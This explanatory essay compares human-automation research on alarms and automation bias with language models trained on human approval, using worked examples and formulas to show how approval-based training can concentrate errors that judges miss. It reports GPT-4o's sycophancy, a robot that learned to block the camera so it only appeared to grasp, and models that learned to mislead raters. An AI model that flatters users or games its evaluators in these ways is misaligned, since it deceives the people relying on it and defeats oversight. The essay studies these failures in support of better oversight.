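# Human-automation research and AI systems trained on human approval: which design lessons still hold

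## How does a system trained on approval differ from ordinary automation?

Human-automation research studies how people work with machines that do part of a job for them, such as autopilots, alarms and diagnostic aids. Designers use it to decide how to warn people, what to explain to them and how to arrange checking. Most of the experiments behind this advice used machines whose faults were unrelated to what the operator could notice. But developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on people's approval of their answers, so an error that nobody notices can earn the same reward as a correct answer.

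A cockpit alarm shows how ordinary automation can fail. On 20 August 2008 a Spanair MD-82 took off from Madrid without extending its flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that give extra lift at low speed. The aircraft stalled and hit the ground, and 154 of the 172 people aboard died. *Lift Deficit* (Lacagnina, 2012) explains that a horn and a synthetic voice should respond when the pilots advance the throttles with the slats retracted, but neither sounded. The official investigation, CIAIAC's *Report A-032/2008* (2011), could not reliably establish why. One possible cause was a faulty relay, an electrically operated switch that enables the warning system while the aircraft is on the ground. Boeing knew of 13 earlier warning failures that mechanics had fixed by replacing that part. The crew had also mistakenly skipped the flap check, and the first officer later read out a setting of 11 degrees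 when the flight recorder showed zero. But nothing in the investigation suggests that the alarm failed because the pilots were distracted, and whether a relay sticks does not depend on who is in the cockpit.

In April 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, updated its model GPT-4o. Among other changes, it added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's usual evaluations had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the model, but some expert testers had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

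This is a company's early diagnosis of its own product. It attributes the problem to several changes in combination and reports no test that isolates the effect of the thumbs ratings. Excessive agreement is also different from factual error. Still, the people who relied on the system supplied part of the signal that shaped it, and many of them seem to have enjoyed the fault, so more ratings from the same users probably would not have fixed it.

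### Automation, reliance and trust

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that human factors researchers have long used as a reference, defines automation as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". Ordinary automation and systems trained on approval both fit this definition. The operator is the person who works with the system, such as a pilot, a nurse or a programmer reading generated code. An operator who has to decide whether an output is right acts as its judge. Reliability is how consistently the system does a given task properly.

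Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. A person who trusts a system expects it to help them towards a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. An operator can trust an aid without relying on it, for instance when there is no time to switch it on. Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did so when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The opposite failure, disuse, occurred in paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

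*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that search software for security flaws, uses a distinction from the older literature between two forms of over-reliance. People commit an error of commission when they follow incorrect advice, as when a programmer pastes in faulty generated code. They commit an error of omission when they miss a problem that the aid did not flag, as when a crew assumes all is well because no alarm has sounded.

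Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Lee and See add that trust should have good resolution, so that a large difference in capability produces a large difference in trust. They also say it should be specific to the function and the moment, as when someone relies on a chatbot for grammar but looks up every reference it supplies.

People base their trust in a system on its record, their understanding of how it works, and what its designers built it for. The designers' purpose is a less reliable basis for trusting a model trained on approval. Its developers may well want correct answers, and an operator who knows this will tend to expect them, but the training rewards answers that people believe are correct, whether or not they are.

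### How approval becomes a training signal

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed it on Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People without special expertise compared pairs of short clips of behaviour and chose the better one, and their choices replaced the reward function that a programmer would otherwise have had to write.

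To train a language model on approval, developers start with a model that has already learned to produce text from a large body of writing. They have it produce several answers to each of many prompts, and people rate the answers or choose between them. These judgments are the approval signal. Because training requires scores for far more answers than people can rate, the developers next train a second model, the reward model, to predict the judgments by giving each answer a score. In the usual formula, the predicted probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives A about 73%. The developers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit people's choices. Finally, they have the language model answer new prompts, score each answer with the reward model, and adjust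 the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

Nothing in the formula refers to whether A or B is true. Truth enters the process only as far as the judges recognised it.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, who measured how well people judged models before and after such training, separate three quantities that the word "reward" tends to blur:

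- **Actual correctness.** This is what the developers really want, for example a program that works. Establishing it usually takes experts without a time limit, often several of them, which makes it too expensive for training on a large scale.
- **Human judgment under time limits.** This is what developers can collect in practice. Hurried judges use shortcuts, overlook subtle errors, and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long.
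- **The training proxy.** This is the automatic score, typically from a reward model, that the training in fact maximises. It inherits the weaknesses of the judgments behind it and can add some of its own.

When a model exploits the gap between the proxy and human judgment, people will often see that something is wrong. Wen and colleagues cite a summariser trained on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap, which learned to score well with barely readable text that any reader would reject. The gap between human judgment and correctness is more troublesome, because there the reader's own judgment is wrong.

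Not every training method uses a reward model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes methods that adjust the language model directly on the preference data. This removes one source of distortion, but the training still depends on people's preferences. Approval is also not the only reward. OpenAI lists correctness, safety and agreement with its written rules of conduct alongside whether users like an answer. When a program can check the result, as with a calculation, developers can reward the result itself. The difference from ordinary automation is therefore a matter of degree, and it is greatest on tasks that programs can't check and people judge badly.

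### Random, systematic and approval-selected errors

The difference that matters for design is how errors arise. Random errors, such as a sensor's occasional misreadings from electrical noise, have no pattern an operator could learn. Systematic errors recur under particular conditions, as when a gauge reads high every time it is cold, and an experienced operator can learn to expect them. Both are *indifferent errors*, meaning that they occur regardless of whether the human judge would notice them, though some happen to be hard to see.

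*Approval-selected errors* are those that remain or spread because judges approved the outputs containing them. Suppose a model summarises leases, and a paralegal has three minutes to rate each summary. One summary gives a rent that contradicts the first page of the lease, and the paralegal rejects it. Another gets the break clause wrong, but the correct version is in an appendix on page 40 and the summary reads well, so the paralegal approves it. Both errors may have been equally accidental at first, but many rounds of such ratings will have discouraged mistakes about the rent much more than mistakes about material in appendices.

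One way to tell these processes apart is to imagine a different judge during training. Other errors would have survived if the paralegal had always read the appendices first, whereas a different pilot would have made no difference to the relay. You can seldom tell from a single wrong answer which process produced it, however, and an error can be hard to catch even if it wasn't selected for. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists "alien mistakes" separately for this reason. For example, an AI agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested, a mistake that few human researchers would make and few reviewers would think to look for.

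Ordinary automation also undergoes some selection, because inspection leaves in place the faults it misses. Preflight checks had exposed the 13 earlier warning failures, and mechanics fixed them, but Spanair required that check only before the first flight of the day, so a fault that developed later could remain until the next morning. However, a relay does not become more likely to fail in a particular way because the crew missed an earlier failure of that kind, whereas training on approval makes whatever the judge accepted more likely to recur.

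### Selection does not require an intention to deceive

A model trained on approval can learn to fool its judges without deciding to. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators saw what the camera saw and approved, and the movement became more frequent. A simple learner of this kind can learn such behavior without any concept of an evaluator. OpenAI added visual cues to the scene to give the evaluators a better view.

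Bowkis and colleagues expect that when AI systems carry out research, optimisation for human approval will concentrate errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They expect this even if no system is scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They base this on how training should work and do not measure the concentration. The distinction between these errors and scheming matters because a scheming system could anticipate a check it had never met and behave well only while the check was running. Selection can only build on what judges have already approved, although habits learned this way may carry over to new tasks and new judges. A check that played no part in training therefore has a better chance against approval-selected errors than against an adversary who plans.

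Wen and colleagues use "unintended" in a related but narrower sense, to mean misleading behaviour that the *developers* did not set out to create. They found that a detection method that worked almost perfectly on a model with deliberately planted flaws did no better than chance on their own model, which was trained with ordinary RLHF. Although they tested only one method on one pair of models, the result is a reason not to assume that tools for finding deliberate sabotage will also find errors that got through because people approved them.

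### Counting what the judge catches

Whether people can work safely with a system depends on how often it is wrong and also on how many of the wrong outputs they recognise. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a judge recognises as wrong. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that a judge accepts as correct. Take an invented example, in which a judge accepts or rejects each of 100 outputs:

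| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong output | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The catch rate is 14 out of 20, or 70%, and the false positive rate is 6 out of 20, or 30%. The two always add up to 100% when every output is either accepted or rejected. "Positive" here means a verdict of "correct", which may confuse readers used to alarms, where a false positive is a warning without a fault. The closest thing to a false alarm in the table is the 8 correct outputs that the judge rejected.

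Now suppose that after further training, 80 outputs are still correct and 20 wrong, but the judge accepts 12 of the wrong ones and treats the correct ones as before. Approval rises from 78 to 84, while the catch rate falls from 70% to 40%. A developer who sees only the approval figures will conclude that the system has improved. Detecting the drop in the catch rate requires held-out truth, meaning correct answers established independently of the judges and kept out of training.

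There is no reason to expect this particular decline when errors do not shift towards whatever the judge overlooks, although the judge may still tire or grow complacent. Much of the established advice on warnings, explanations, review and trust comes from settings of that kind. A given lesson may hold, need changing or fail when applied to a system trained on approval, depending on how far it relies on errors staying where people have learned to look for them.

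## What did the classic experiments assume about how automation fails?

Real automation failures are rare, so researchers studying how people respond to them usually write faults into the software in advance and give every participant the same ones, or the same proportion of them. This is good practice because it allows a fair comparison between participants. It also means that nothing a participant overlooks can change which faults come next.

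### Failures written in advance

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people work on a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine missed one. The experimenters defined the routine's reliability as the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some people this percentage stayed constant, either high or low, and for others it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing the routine's failures. When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the reliability.

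The usual lesson is that steady performance makes operators complacent and some variation keeps them alert. This depends on operators noticing when performance drops. In this experiment they could, since people with nothing else to do found the failures easily. If most of a system's errors are of a kind its users overlook, its reliability can vary widely and still seem constant to them.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's 1999 experiment compared people doing the same task with and without an aid. Skitka describes the procedure in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters programmed it not to announce six of the events and to give a wrong instruction for six others, and they varied the order of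 the flights. They warned the students that the aid could make mistakes and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18 (3%). These misses were errors of omission. The aided students also made errors of commission, following an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six wrong instructions even though their gauges showed that the instructions were wrong. Almost a quarter of them followed all six. The aided group still responded correctly to more events overall, 88.67 against 83.68, because the aid was right about the other 88. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that people should work without such aids.

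The aided students underestimated the aid's reliability but still failed to check it. It announced 94% of events, while their average estimate was 81%. Students who believed that following the aid made them more accurate, or that it had taken over responsibility for the task, tended to make more errors of both kinds.

The 3% figure matters most for a comparison with language models because it shows that almost anyone who was watching could catch these faults. The experiment therefore measured whether people looked. With a model trained on approval, people may look carefully and still see nothing wrong. Advice to consult the gauges helps only where people have a comparable source of information, one they can read that is accurate and independent of the system.

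Another experiment by Skitka compared 48 pairs with 48 people working alone. The second person made no measurable difference to either kind of error. Neither did an instruction to verify the aid's advice or the word "Verify" on the screen, though explaining the two kinds of error beforehand did reduce errors of commission. The results suggest that a second person adds little when both people rely on the same aid, but with so many conditions in a modest sample, the experiment could have missed small benefits.

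### How reliable does an aid have to be?

In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) fitted a line to 35 data points from 20 studies, relating an aid's reliability to the performance of people using it. According to that line, an aid had to be more than about 70% reliable to be better than none. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a paper on cockpit displays of air traffic, gives a threshold of around 75% and adds that people may keep depending on an aid below it, even when they would do better to ignore its advice.

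A threshold of this kind is an average over many tasks, so it treats an aid's reliability as one number, regardless of which errors the aid makes. Skitka did the same in later studies, which gave participants written scenarios and told them an aid was 99%, 80% or 50% reliable. This simplification is reasonable if people recognise a similar share of the errors in each case.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Suppose a person working alone gets a share *h* of cases right. With an aid of reliability *r*, the person accepts every correct output, recognises a share *c* of the wrong ones (the catch rate), and puts right every error recognised. The share of cases that end up right is then r + (1 − r) × c, and the aid helps only if

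r > (h − c) / (1 − c).

If a person gets 85% right alone and catches 70% of the aid's errors, the aid helps whenever it is more than 50% reliable. If the person catches only 10% of the errors, the aid has to be more than 83% reliable. An aid that is 80% reliable would therefore raise accuracy to 94% for someone who catches 70% of its errors, but lower it to 82% for someone who catches 10%. The example leaves out the time an aid saves and the harm false alarms do, but it shows why a published threshold doesn't carry over to a system whose errors are harder to catch than those in the original studies.

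### Errors that people can see and learn from

Some researchers did vary the kind of error. In *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids*, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had people search for targets with an automated aid. In one experiment the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials, and in another the researchers also varied whether it missed targets or raised false alarms. People who saw the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on difficult trials, where its help would have been useful, and their overall performance suffered.

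People seem to reason that a machine that fails at something simple must be worse at something hard. This inference is fair for a colleague but often wrong for a machine, because the tasks that are hard for a machine may be quite different from those that are hard for people. The usual advice to designers is therefore to avoid blatant errors or explain them, so that people don't reject a useful aid. Training on approval already tends to remove blatant errors, because those are the errors that judges mark down. People would then distrust the aid less, whether or not it had improved on difficult cases, and they would lose one of the few signs that might have made them check.

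This argument is limited because AI systems still make errors on easy tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes current abilities as "jagged". The leading systems answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggle with tasks such as counting the objects in an image. Users will still come across some of the obvious failures that Madhavan and colleagues studied, but the frequency of those failures is not a safe guide to how common the less obvious ones are.

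A person can also learn *where* an aid goes wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues (2019) used the term "error boundary" for the division between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. They built a game in which people inspected objects on an assembly line and decided whether to accept an AI system's recommendation. The objects differed in features such as colour, shape and size, and the experimenters chose which combinations would lead to errors. People learned the boundary more easily and worked better with the system when they could describe the boundary in few terms, as in "it gets small red objects wrong", and when the system consistently erred on objects that fit the description.

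In practice, a slightly less accurate system can be the better partner if people can learn its error boundary. To learn it, they have to find out when they were wrong, as players in the game did after each decision. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a long contract may never find out. Approval-selected errors can also have a simple boundary, such as "details in appendices that the raters skipped", but users can't discover it by comparing the outputs they rejected with those they accepted, because these errors are among the accepted outputs. Someone with independent access to the correct answers would have to find the boundary and tell them.

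### What is trust worth when appearing trustworthy earns a reward?

Lee and See name three bases of trust: *performance* (the system's record), *process* (how it works) and *purpose* (what its designers built it for).

Performance is the most natural basis for trust, and it works well for much ordinary automation because the outcome becomes known whatever the operator thought at the time. A pilot soon learns whether the autopilot held its altitude. But when the user's own judgment is the only record of the outcome, every error the user misses counts as a success. A long run of satisfactory answers should therefore be given weight in proportion to how many are confirmed by something other than the user's impression. That may be most of them for code that runs against thorough tests, and very few for legal or medical advice.

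Information about process is more useful, provided it describes how the model was trained. Few users could follow a language model's internal calculations, and raters may have rewarded its explanations of its own reasoning for sounding good. But a user who knows that a model was trained on the approval of hurried raters can look hardest at whatever those raters would have skipped.

A system's purpose is least useful as a basis for trust when it is the only basis. Lee and See observed that people infer one basis from another, for example sound methods from good performance. This often works with ordinary automation, since an instrument that has been accurate for years probably does measure what its makers intended. With a system trained on approval, users can start from a record that looks better than it should because they missed some errors, and end up with unjustified confidence about how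 the system works and what it is for.

### The operator and the aid as two detectors

Engineers use the mathematics of signal detection theory to describe an operator who works with an alarm. The theory applies to any detector, human or machine, that must decide from uncertain evidence whether a signal is present. Here, the signal is a fault. The *hit rate* is the share of faults that the detector reports, which is the catch rate when a person is judging outputs. The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound cases that it reports as faults. The detector's threshold, or criterion, is how much evidence it needs before reporting a fault. Lowering the criterion raises both rates.

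To separate the ability to tell faults from sound cases from mere readiness to raise the alarm, researchers compute sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate).

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A detector that does no better than guessing has a d′ of 0. One that reports 84% of faults and raises false alarms on 16% of sound cases has a d′ of about 2.

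Sensitivity depends on the faults as much as on the person. The judge of 100 outputs in the previous section rejected 10% of the correct ones throughout, while the catch rate fell from 70% to 40%. This means d′ fell from about 1.8 to 1.0, although the judge's eyesight, knowledge and effort had not changed.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied the theory to control rooms, flight decks and automated factories, where an alarm alerts an operator to a possible fault and the operator investigates. They showed that the criterion that works best for the alarm alone is usually not the best one for the alarm and operator together. The best setting depends on the operator's workload and how the operator responds to alarms, so designers can improve results a great deal by adjusting it to workload.

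In a closely related model by Robinson and Sorkin, the operator uses one criterion after an alarm and a stricter one after silence. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, give the combined hit rate as

H_team = H_aid × H_operator|alarm + (1 − H_aid) × H_operator|silence.

If the aid reports 90% of faults, and the operator confirms 95% of those but finds only half of the faults the aid missed, the team catches 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 90.5%. To predict the last term from how well the operator finds faults without the aid, a designer has to assume that the faults the aid missed are no harder for a person to find than any others.

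Some of the models that Bartlett and McCarley compare make this assumption in their arithmetic. In one, the team overlooks a fault only if both the aid and the operator do, and the model multiplies the two miss rates. An aid that misses 10% of faults and an operator who misses 20% would together miss 2%. This is correct only if their misses are independent. If they have a correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

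m_aid × m_operator + ρ × √(m_aid(1 − m_aid) × m_operator(1 − m_operator)).

With the same miss rates, a correlation of 0.25 raises the share of faults that both miss from 2% to 5%. At a correlation of two thirds it reaches 10%, which means the operator catches none of the faults the aid misses. Measuring the aid and the operator separately would give the same 10% and 20% in all three cases.

Bartlett and McCarley explicitly assume independence for the best strategy, in which the operator weights the aid's evidence and their own by how sensitive each is. The team's sensitivity is then the square root of the sum of the two squared sensitivities, so two detectors with a d′ of 2 reach about 2.8 together. Participants fell far short of this when they judged whether images of coloured dots were mainly blue or mainly orange, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. Their results came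 closest to the two least efficient of seven models. In one highly inefficient model, the person tosses a coin whenever they and the aid disagree.

More recent work on AI supports this. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. People are thus bad at combining their judgment with a machine's even when its errors are unrelated to their own.

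Sorkin and Woods described the operator and the alarm as watching "partially correlated noisy channels", since both may depend on the same sensors or struggle in the same conditions. The correlation in such a model is a fixed property of the plant and its instruments. Elvers and Elrif (1997) set it experimentally in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, giving the person and the alarm information that was dependent, partially independent or wholly independent. But training an AI system on a person's verdicts discourages the errors the person catches and leaves the rest, which could gradually raise the correlation and make earlier measurements of it out of date.

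### Did the field assume random errors?

Human-automation research did not always assume random errors, and it has useful lessons for language models. Many experiments did treat errors as random, though. Experimenters often scattered failures through a session so that participants couldn't predict them, summarized an aid's performance as a single percentage, and used models in which the aid's mistakes were independent of the person's.

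Researchers have long studied systematic faults, and *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reviews several from outside the laboratory. In the first fatal US accident involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky while the driver, who had ignored several alerts, was watching a film. At the UK Post Office, a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, and managers believed the system despite substantial evidence against it. Because these faults were systematic, a similar trailer against a similar sky could well have defeated Autopilot again. But the driver's inattention did not make the trailer harder to distinguish, and managers' belief in earlier false shortfalls did not make the accounting software produce more of them.

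The field also studied failures that people and machines share. Besides the work on correlated channels, Alberdi and colleagues (2009) examined alerting systems in health care, including their diversity, the degree to which two checkers fail on different cases. They warned that the term "over-reliance" can mislead, because several mechanisms may produce behaviour that looks like excessive trust. Organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes. The warning applies well to approval-selected errors, because a reviewer who misses one may have checked as carefully as anyone could ask and still look complacent to an investigator.

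Research on suspicion comes closer still, because it deals with people who want the operator to be wrong. Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield (2014), in *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion*, drew on psychology, communication, management and other fields to describe how operators come to suspect that someone is manipulating their information, as in a cyberattack. They defined suspicion as three things occurring together: uncertainty, increased mental activity such as thinking of other explanations for a discrepancy, and a perception that someone may intend harm. They proposed that trust inhibits suspicion and that distrust can set it off. The paper was a theoretical review and left its propositions for others to test.

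An attacker who knows what operators check will target something they don't check. The resulting errors depend on the limits of human attention, much as approval-selected errors do, so this work shows that the field considered more than random faults. But the remedy does not carry over easily to approval-selected errors. In this account, an operator becomes suspicious after noticing a discrepancy and wondering who might be behind it. Approval-selected errors survive because judges noticed no discrepancy, and they may have nobody behind them. A user who looks for signs of malice in a chatbot's answer will usually find none, and may be reassured by that.

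The narrower claim is that the operator's verdicts did not shape the errors in the classic experiments and models. An experimenter's script, a sensor's physics or an enemy's plan determined what went wrong, and a participant who accepted a wrong output did not make the next one more like it. This claim is easier to defend, but it also has exceptions. Fraudsters were reusing the messages that victims fell for, and so selecting on human error, long before anyone trained a chatbot. In another 2019 paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues found that retraining a system can raise its accuracy and still harm the team, because users go on trusting it in cases it used to get right and now gets wrong. They proposed penalising new errors of that kind during retraining. This brings users' expectations into the training, but correct answers, rather than users' approval, still determine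 what counts as an error.

If the narrower claim is right, the research on how people behave remains useful. People will probably still check too little when they are busy and leave responsibility to the machine, wherever its errors come from. Kahn and colleagues treat automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system even against contrary evidence, as a growing problem as AI spreads into policing, immigration and welfare. The scale has changed, with at least 700 million people now using the leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. Figures for how often people catch errors carry over less readily, because each depends on which errors the experimenter chose.

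Some studies of current AI have the same gap. Recchia and colleagues work on scalable oversight, which seeks ways for people to supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check unaided. They report that few experiments have examined cognitive biases in that setting. They describe a common baseline called consultancy, in which a human or machine expert argues for one answer to a question. The experimenters assign the expert the correct answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees will be right half the time. The assignment determines when the expert is wrong, much as the script did in Skitka's simulator.

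Recchia and colleagues contrast this with *open consultancy*, a version Roger proposed in 2024. The model chooses which answer to defend and writes a justification, an evaluator estimates the probability that the answer is correct, and the developers use that estimate as the model's training reward. Rewarding the model this way reproduces the feature that the classic experiments left out. Recchia and colleagues agreed that open consultancy would be a harder test, but in their own experiments they let the model choose its answer without training it to convince the evaluator.

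## How does selection by approval change which errors remain?

Training a system on people's approval can make it more accurate while making its remaining errors harder to find. A constructed example shows how both can happen at once, and when further training starts to do more harm than good.

Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, of which 70 are correct, 20 obviously wrong and 10 subtly wrong. In one round of selection, judges accept or reject each output, and the developers then retrain the model to produce the three kinds in the same proportions as among the accepted outputs. The judges' standards stay the same throughout, and all the figures are invented.

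### Case A: judges recognise the correct answers

In the first case, judges approve all the correct outputs, 10% of the obviously wrong ones and 80% of the subtly wrong ones.

| | First 100 outputs | Approval rate | Accepted | Next 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 100% | 70 | 87.5 |
| Obviously wrong | 20 | 10% | 2 | 2.5 |
| Subtly wrong | 10 | 80% | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | | 80 | 100 |

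Accuracy rises from 70% to 87.5%, but the share of wrong outputs that the judges recognise falls from 67% (20 of 30) to 34% (4.25 of 12.5 in the next 100 outputs). The judges are as careful as before, and their share falls because most of the errors they were good at catching have gone.

Training reduces the number of wrong outputs that get past the judges from 10 to 8.25 per 100, so users are better off. But a designer who assumed that the catch rate measured before training still held would expect only about 4 per 100, about half the actual number.

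Case A keeps improving with further rounds. Judges approve correct outputs slightly more often than subtly wrong ones, so subtle errors also decline, but more slowly. After ten rounds, accuracy is above 98% and the catch rate has settled at about 20%.

### Case B: the correct answer is harder to approve

A correct answer is sometimes less appealing than a wrong one. An accurate summary of a lease's break clause may need three conditions and an exception, while a wrong summary fits in one clear sentence. Suppose judges approve 80% of correct outputs, 10% of obviously wrong ones and 90% of subtly wrong ones. They reject some correct outputs because those are hard to follow.

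| Rounds of selection | Accuracy | Approval | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 67% | 63% |
| 1 | 84% | 79% | 25% |
| 2 | 84% | 81% | 12% |
| 5 | 80% | 82% | 10% |
| 10 | 68% | 83% | 10% |
| 17 | 49% | 85% | 10% |

For the first two rounds, this looks much like Case A, because the main effect of selection is to remove obvious errors. Accuracy peaks at 84.4% in the second round. After that, hardly any obvious errors remain, and selection mainly replaces correct answers with subtly wrong ones. By the seventeenth round, most outputs are wrong.

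Approval rises throughout. It cannot fall while the judges' standards stay fixed, because each round gives more weight to the kinds of output that judges approve more often than average. The approval figures therefore don't show when the peak has been reached. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves a general result of this kind for models repeatedly retrained on outputs that users have picked. If the users pick according to some reward, the retraining maximises the expected value of that reward, even though the model never has access to the reward or the rejected outputs.

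### The rule behind the example

Each round multiplies the amount of each kind of output by its approval rate, and then rescales the total to 100. After *n* rounds,

share of a kind ∝ starting share × (approval rate)^n.

Case B starts with one subtly wrong output for every seven correct ones, and each round multiplies that ratio by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. The two kinds become equally common when 1.125^n reaches 7, between the sixteenth and seventeenth rounds. With a smaller difference in approval, the share of correct outputs would still decline, but more slowly.

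Prolonged selection therefore harms accuracy when, among the answers the model already sometimes produces, judges approve a wrong one more often than any correct one. Selection can't make an answer more common if the model never produces it, since multiplying zero by any approval rate leaves zero. If the model sometimes produces a clear, correct summary of the break clause, selection may favor it over the misleading one.

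In a single round, accuracy rises if judges approve correct outputs more often, on average, than wrong ones. The difference between these two approval rates is Youden's index, J, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modeled training with automatic checkers that make mistakes, such as imperfect tests for computer programs. In their mathematical model, wrong answers die out when J is above zero and take over when it is below zero. As long as J stays positive, a poor checker slows learning but doesn't change the final result. They also added artificial errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python code. As predicted, its accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

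Case B is consistent with this because J falls during selection. J starts at 43 percentage points (80% approval for correct outputs against 37% for wrong ones). After one round, the remaining errors are mostly subtle and J is down to 4.5 points. After two rounds, J is about −8 and accuracy starts to fall. Rad and colleagues assume that all wrong answers have the same chance of fooling the checker, though they note that error rates may drift during training and that J gives only the direction of change at each moment. When some errors are much more convincing than others, selection itself causes the drift.

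It is not known how often this happens with real checkers, but some evidence is reassuring. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment (one planned in advance) on sets of program tests that let some wrong programs through. The tests still separated right from wrong programs on average, and training against them did not amplify the wrong ones in any of the three model families examined. But the paper warns that averages are "the wrong resolution" for checking the quality of rewards, because the leaks are uneven. Testing programs by running them is also a favourable case, since clear writing can't affect the result.

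### From rounds of selection to rewards

Developers seldom train models in distinct rounds of accepting and rejecting. In RLHF they usually maximise a reward while penalising the model for moving too far from where it started. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. The training then looks for the highest value of

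average reward − β × KL divergence,

where β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back. At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. This requires r(y) − β × log(p_new(y)/p_old(y)) to be the same for every answer *y*, where r(y) is the answer's reward and p_old and p_new are its probabilities before and after training. Rearranging gives

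p_new(y) = p_old(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads this as updating a belief, with the original model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. As *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, the form is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check of correctness.

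The constructed example is the special case in which the reward *r* is the logarithm of the approval rate and 1/β is the number of rounds, *n*. Then exp(*r*/β) equals exp(*n* × log(approval rate)), which is the approval rate raised to the power *n*, as in the rule above. Seventeen rounds correspond to a β of 1/17, and a weaker penalty (a smaller β) has the same effect as more rounds.

In Case B the subtly wrong answers have a reward of log 0.9 and the correct ones log 0.8, a lead of about 0.12. If a reward model gave these scores, the preference formula used in RLHF would predict that judges choose the subtly wrong answer over the correct one 53% of the time, which anyone reading the ratings would probably take for a tie. With a β of 1/17, the same lead multiplies the odds of a subtly wrong answer over a correct one by 7.4, enough to overturn a starting advantage of seven to one for the correct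 answers.

The formula describes the ideal result of training, which real training only approximates. A neural network does not adjust each answer separately, so rewarding one fluent summary can change how it writes all its summaries, including kinds of answer it rarely or never produced before. The judges' preferences can change too. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses repeated retraining when people's tastes gradually shift towards what the model shows them. If users' selections are the only training data, whichever output has an initial advantage eventually crowds out the rest. If developers mix in enough reference data from elsewhere, the model reaches the same stable outcome from any starting point, and they can influence that outcome through their choice of data.

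### Judges who see only part of what happened

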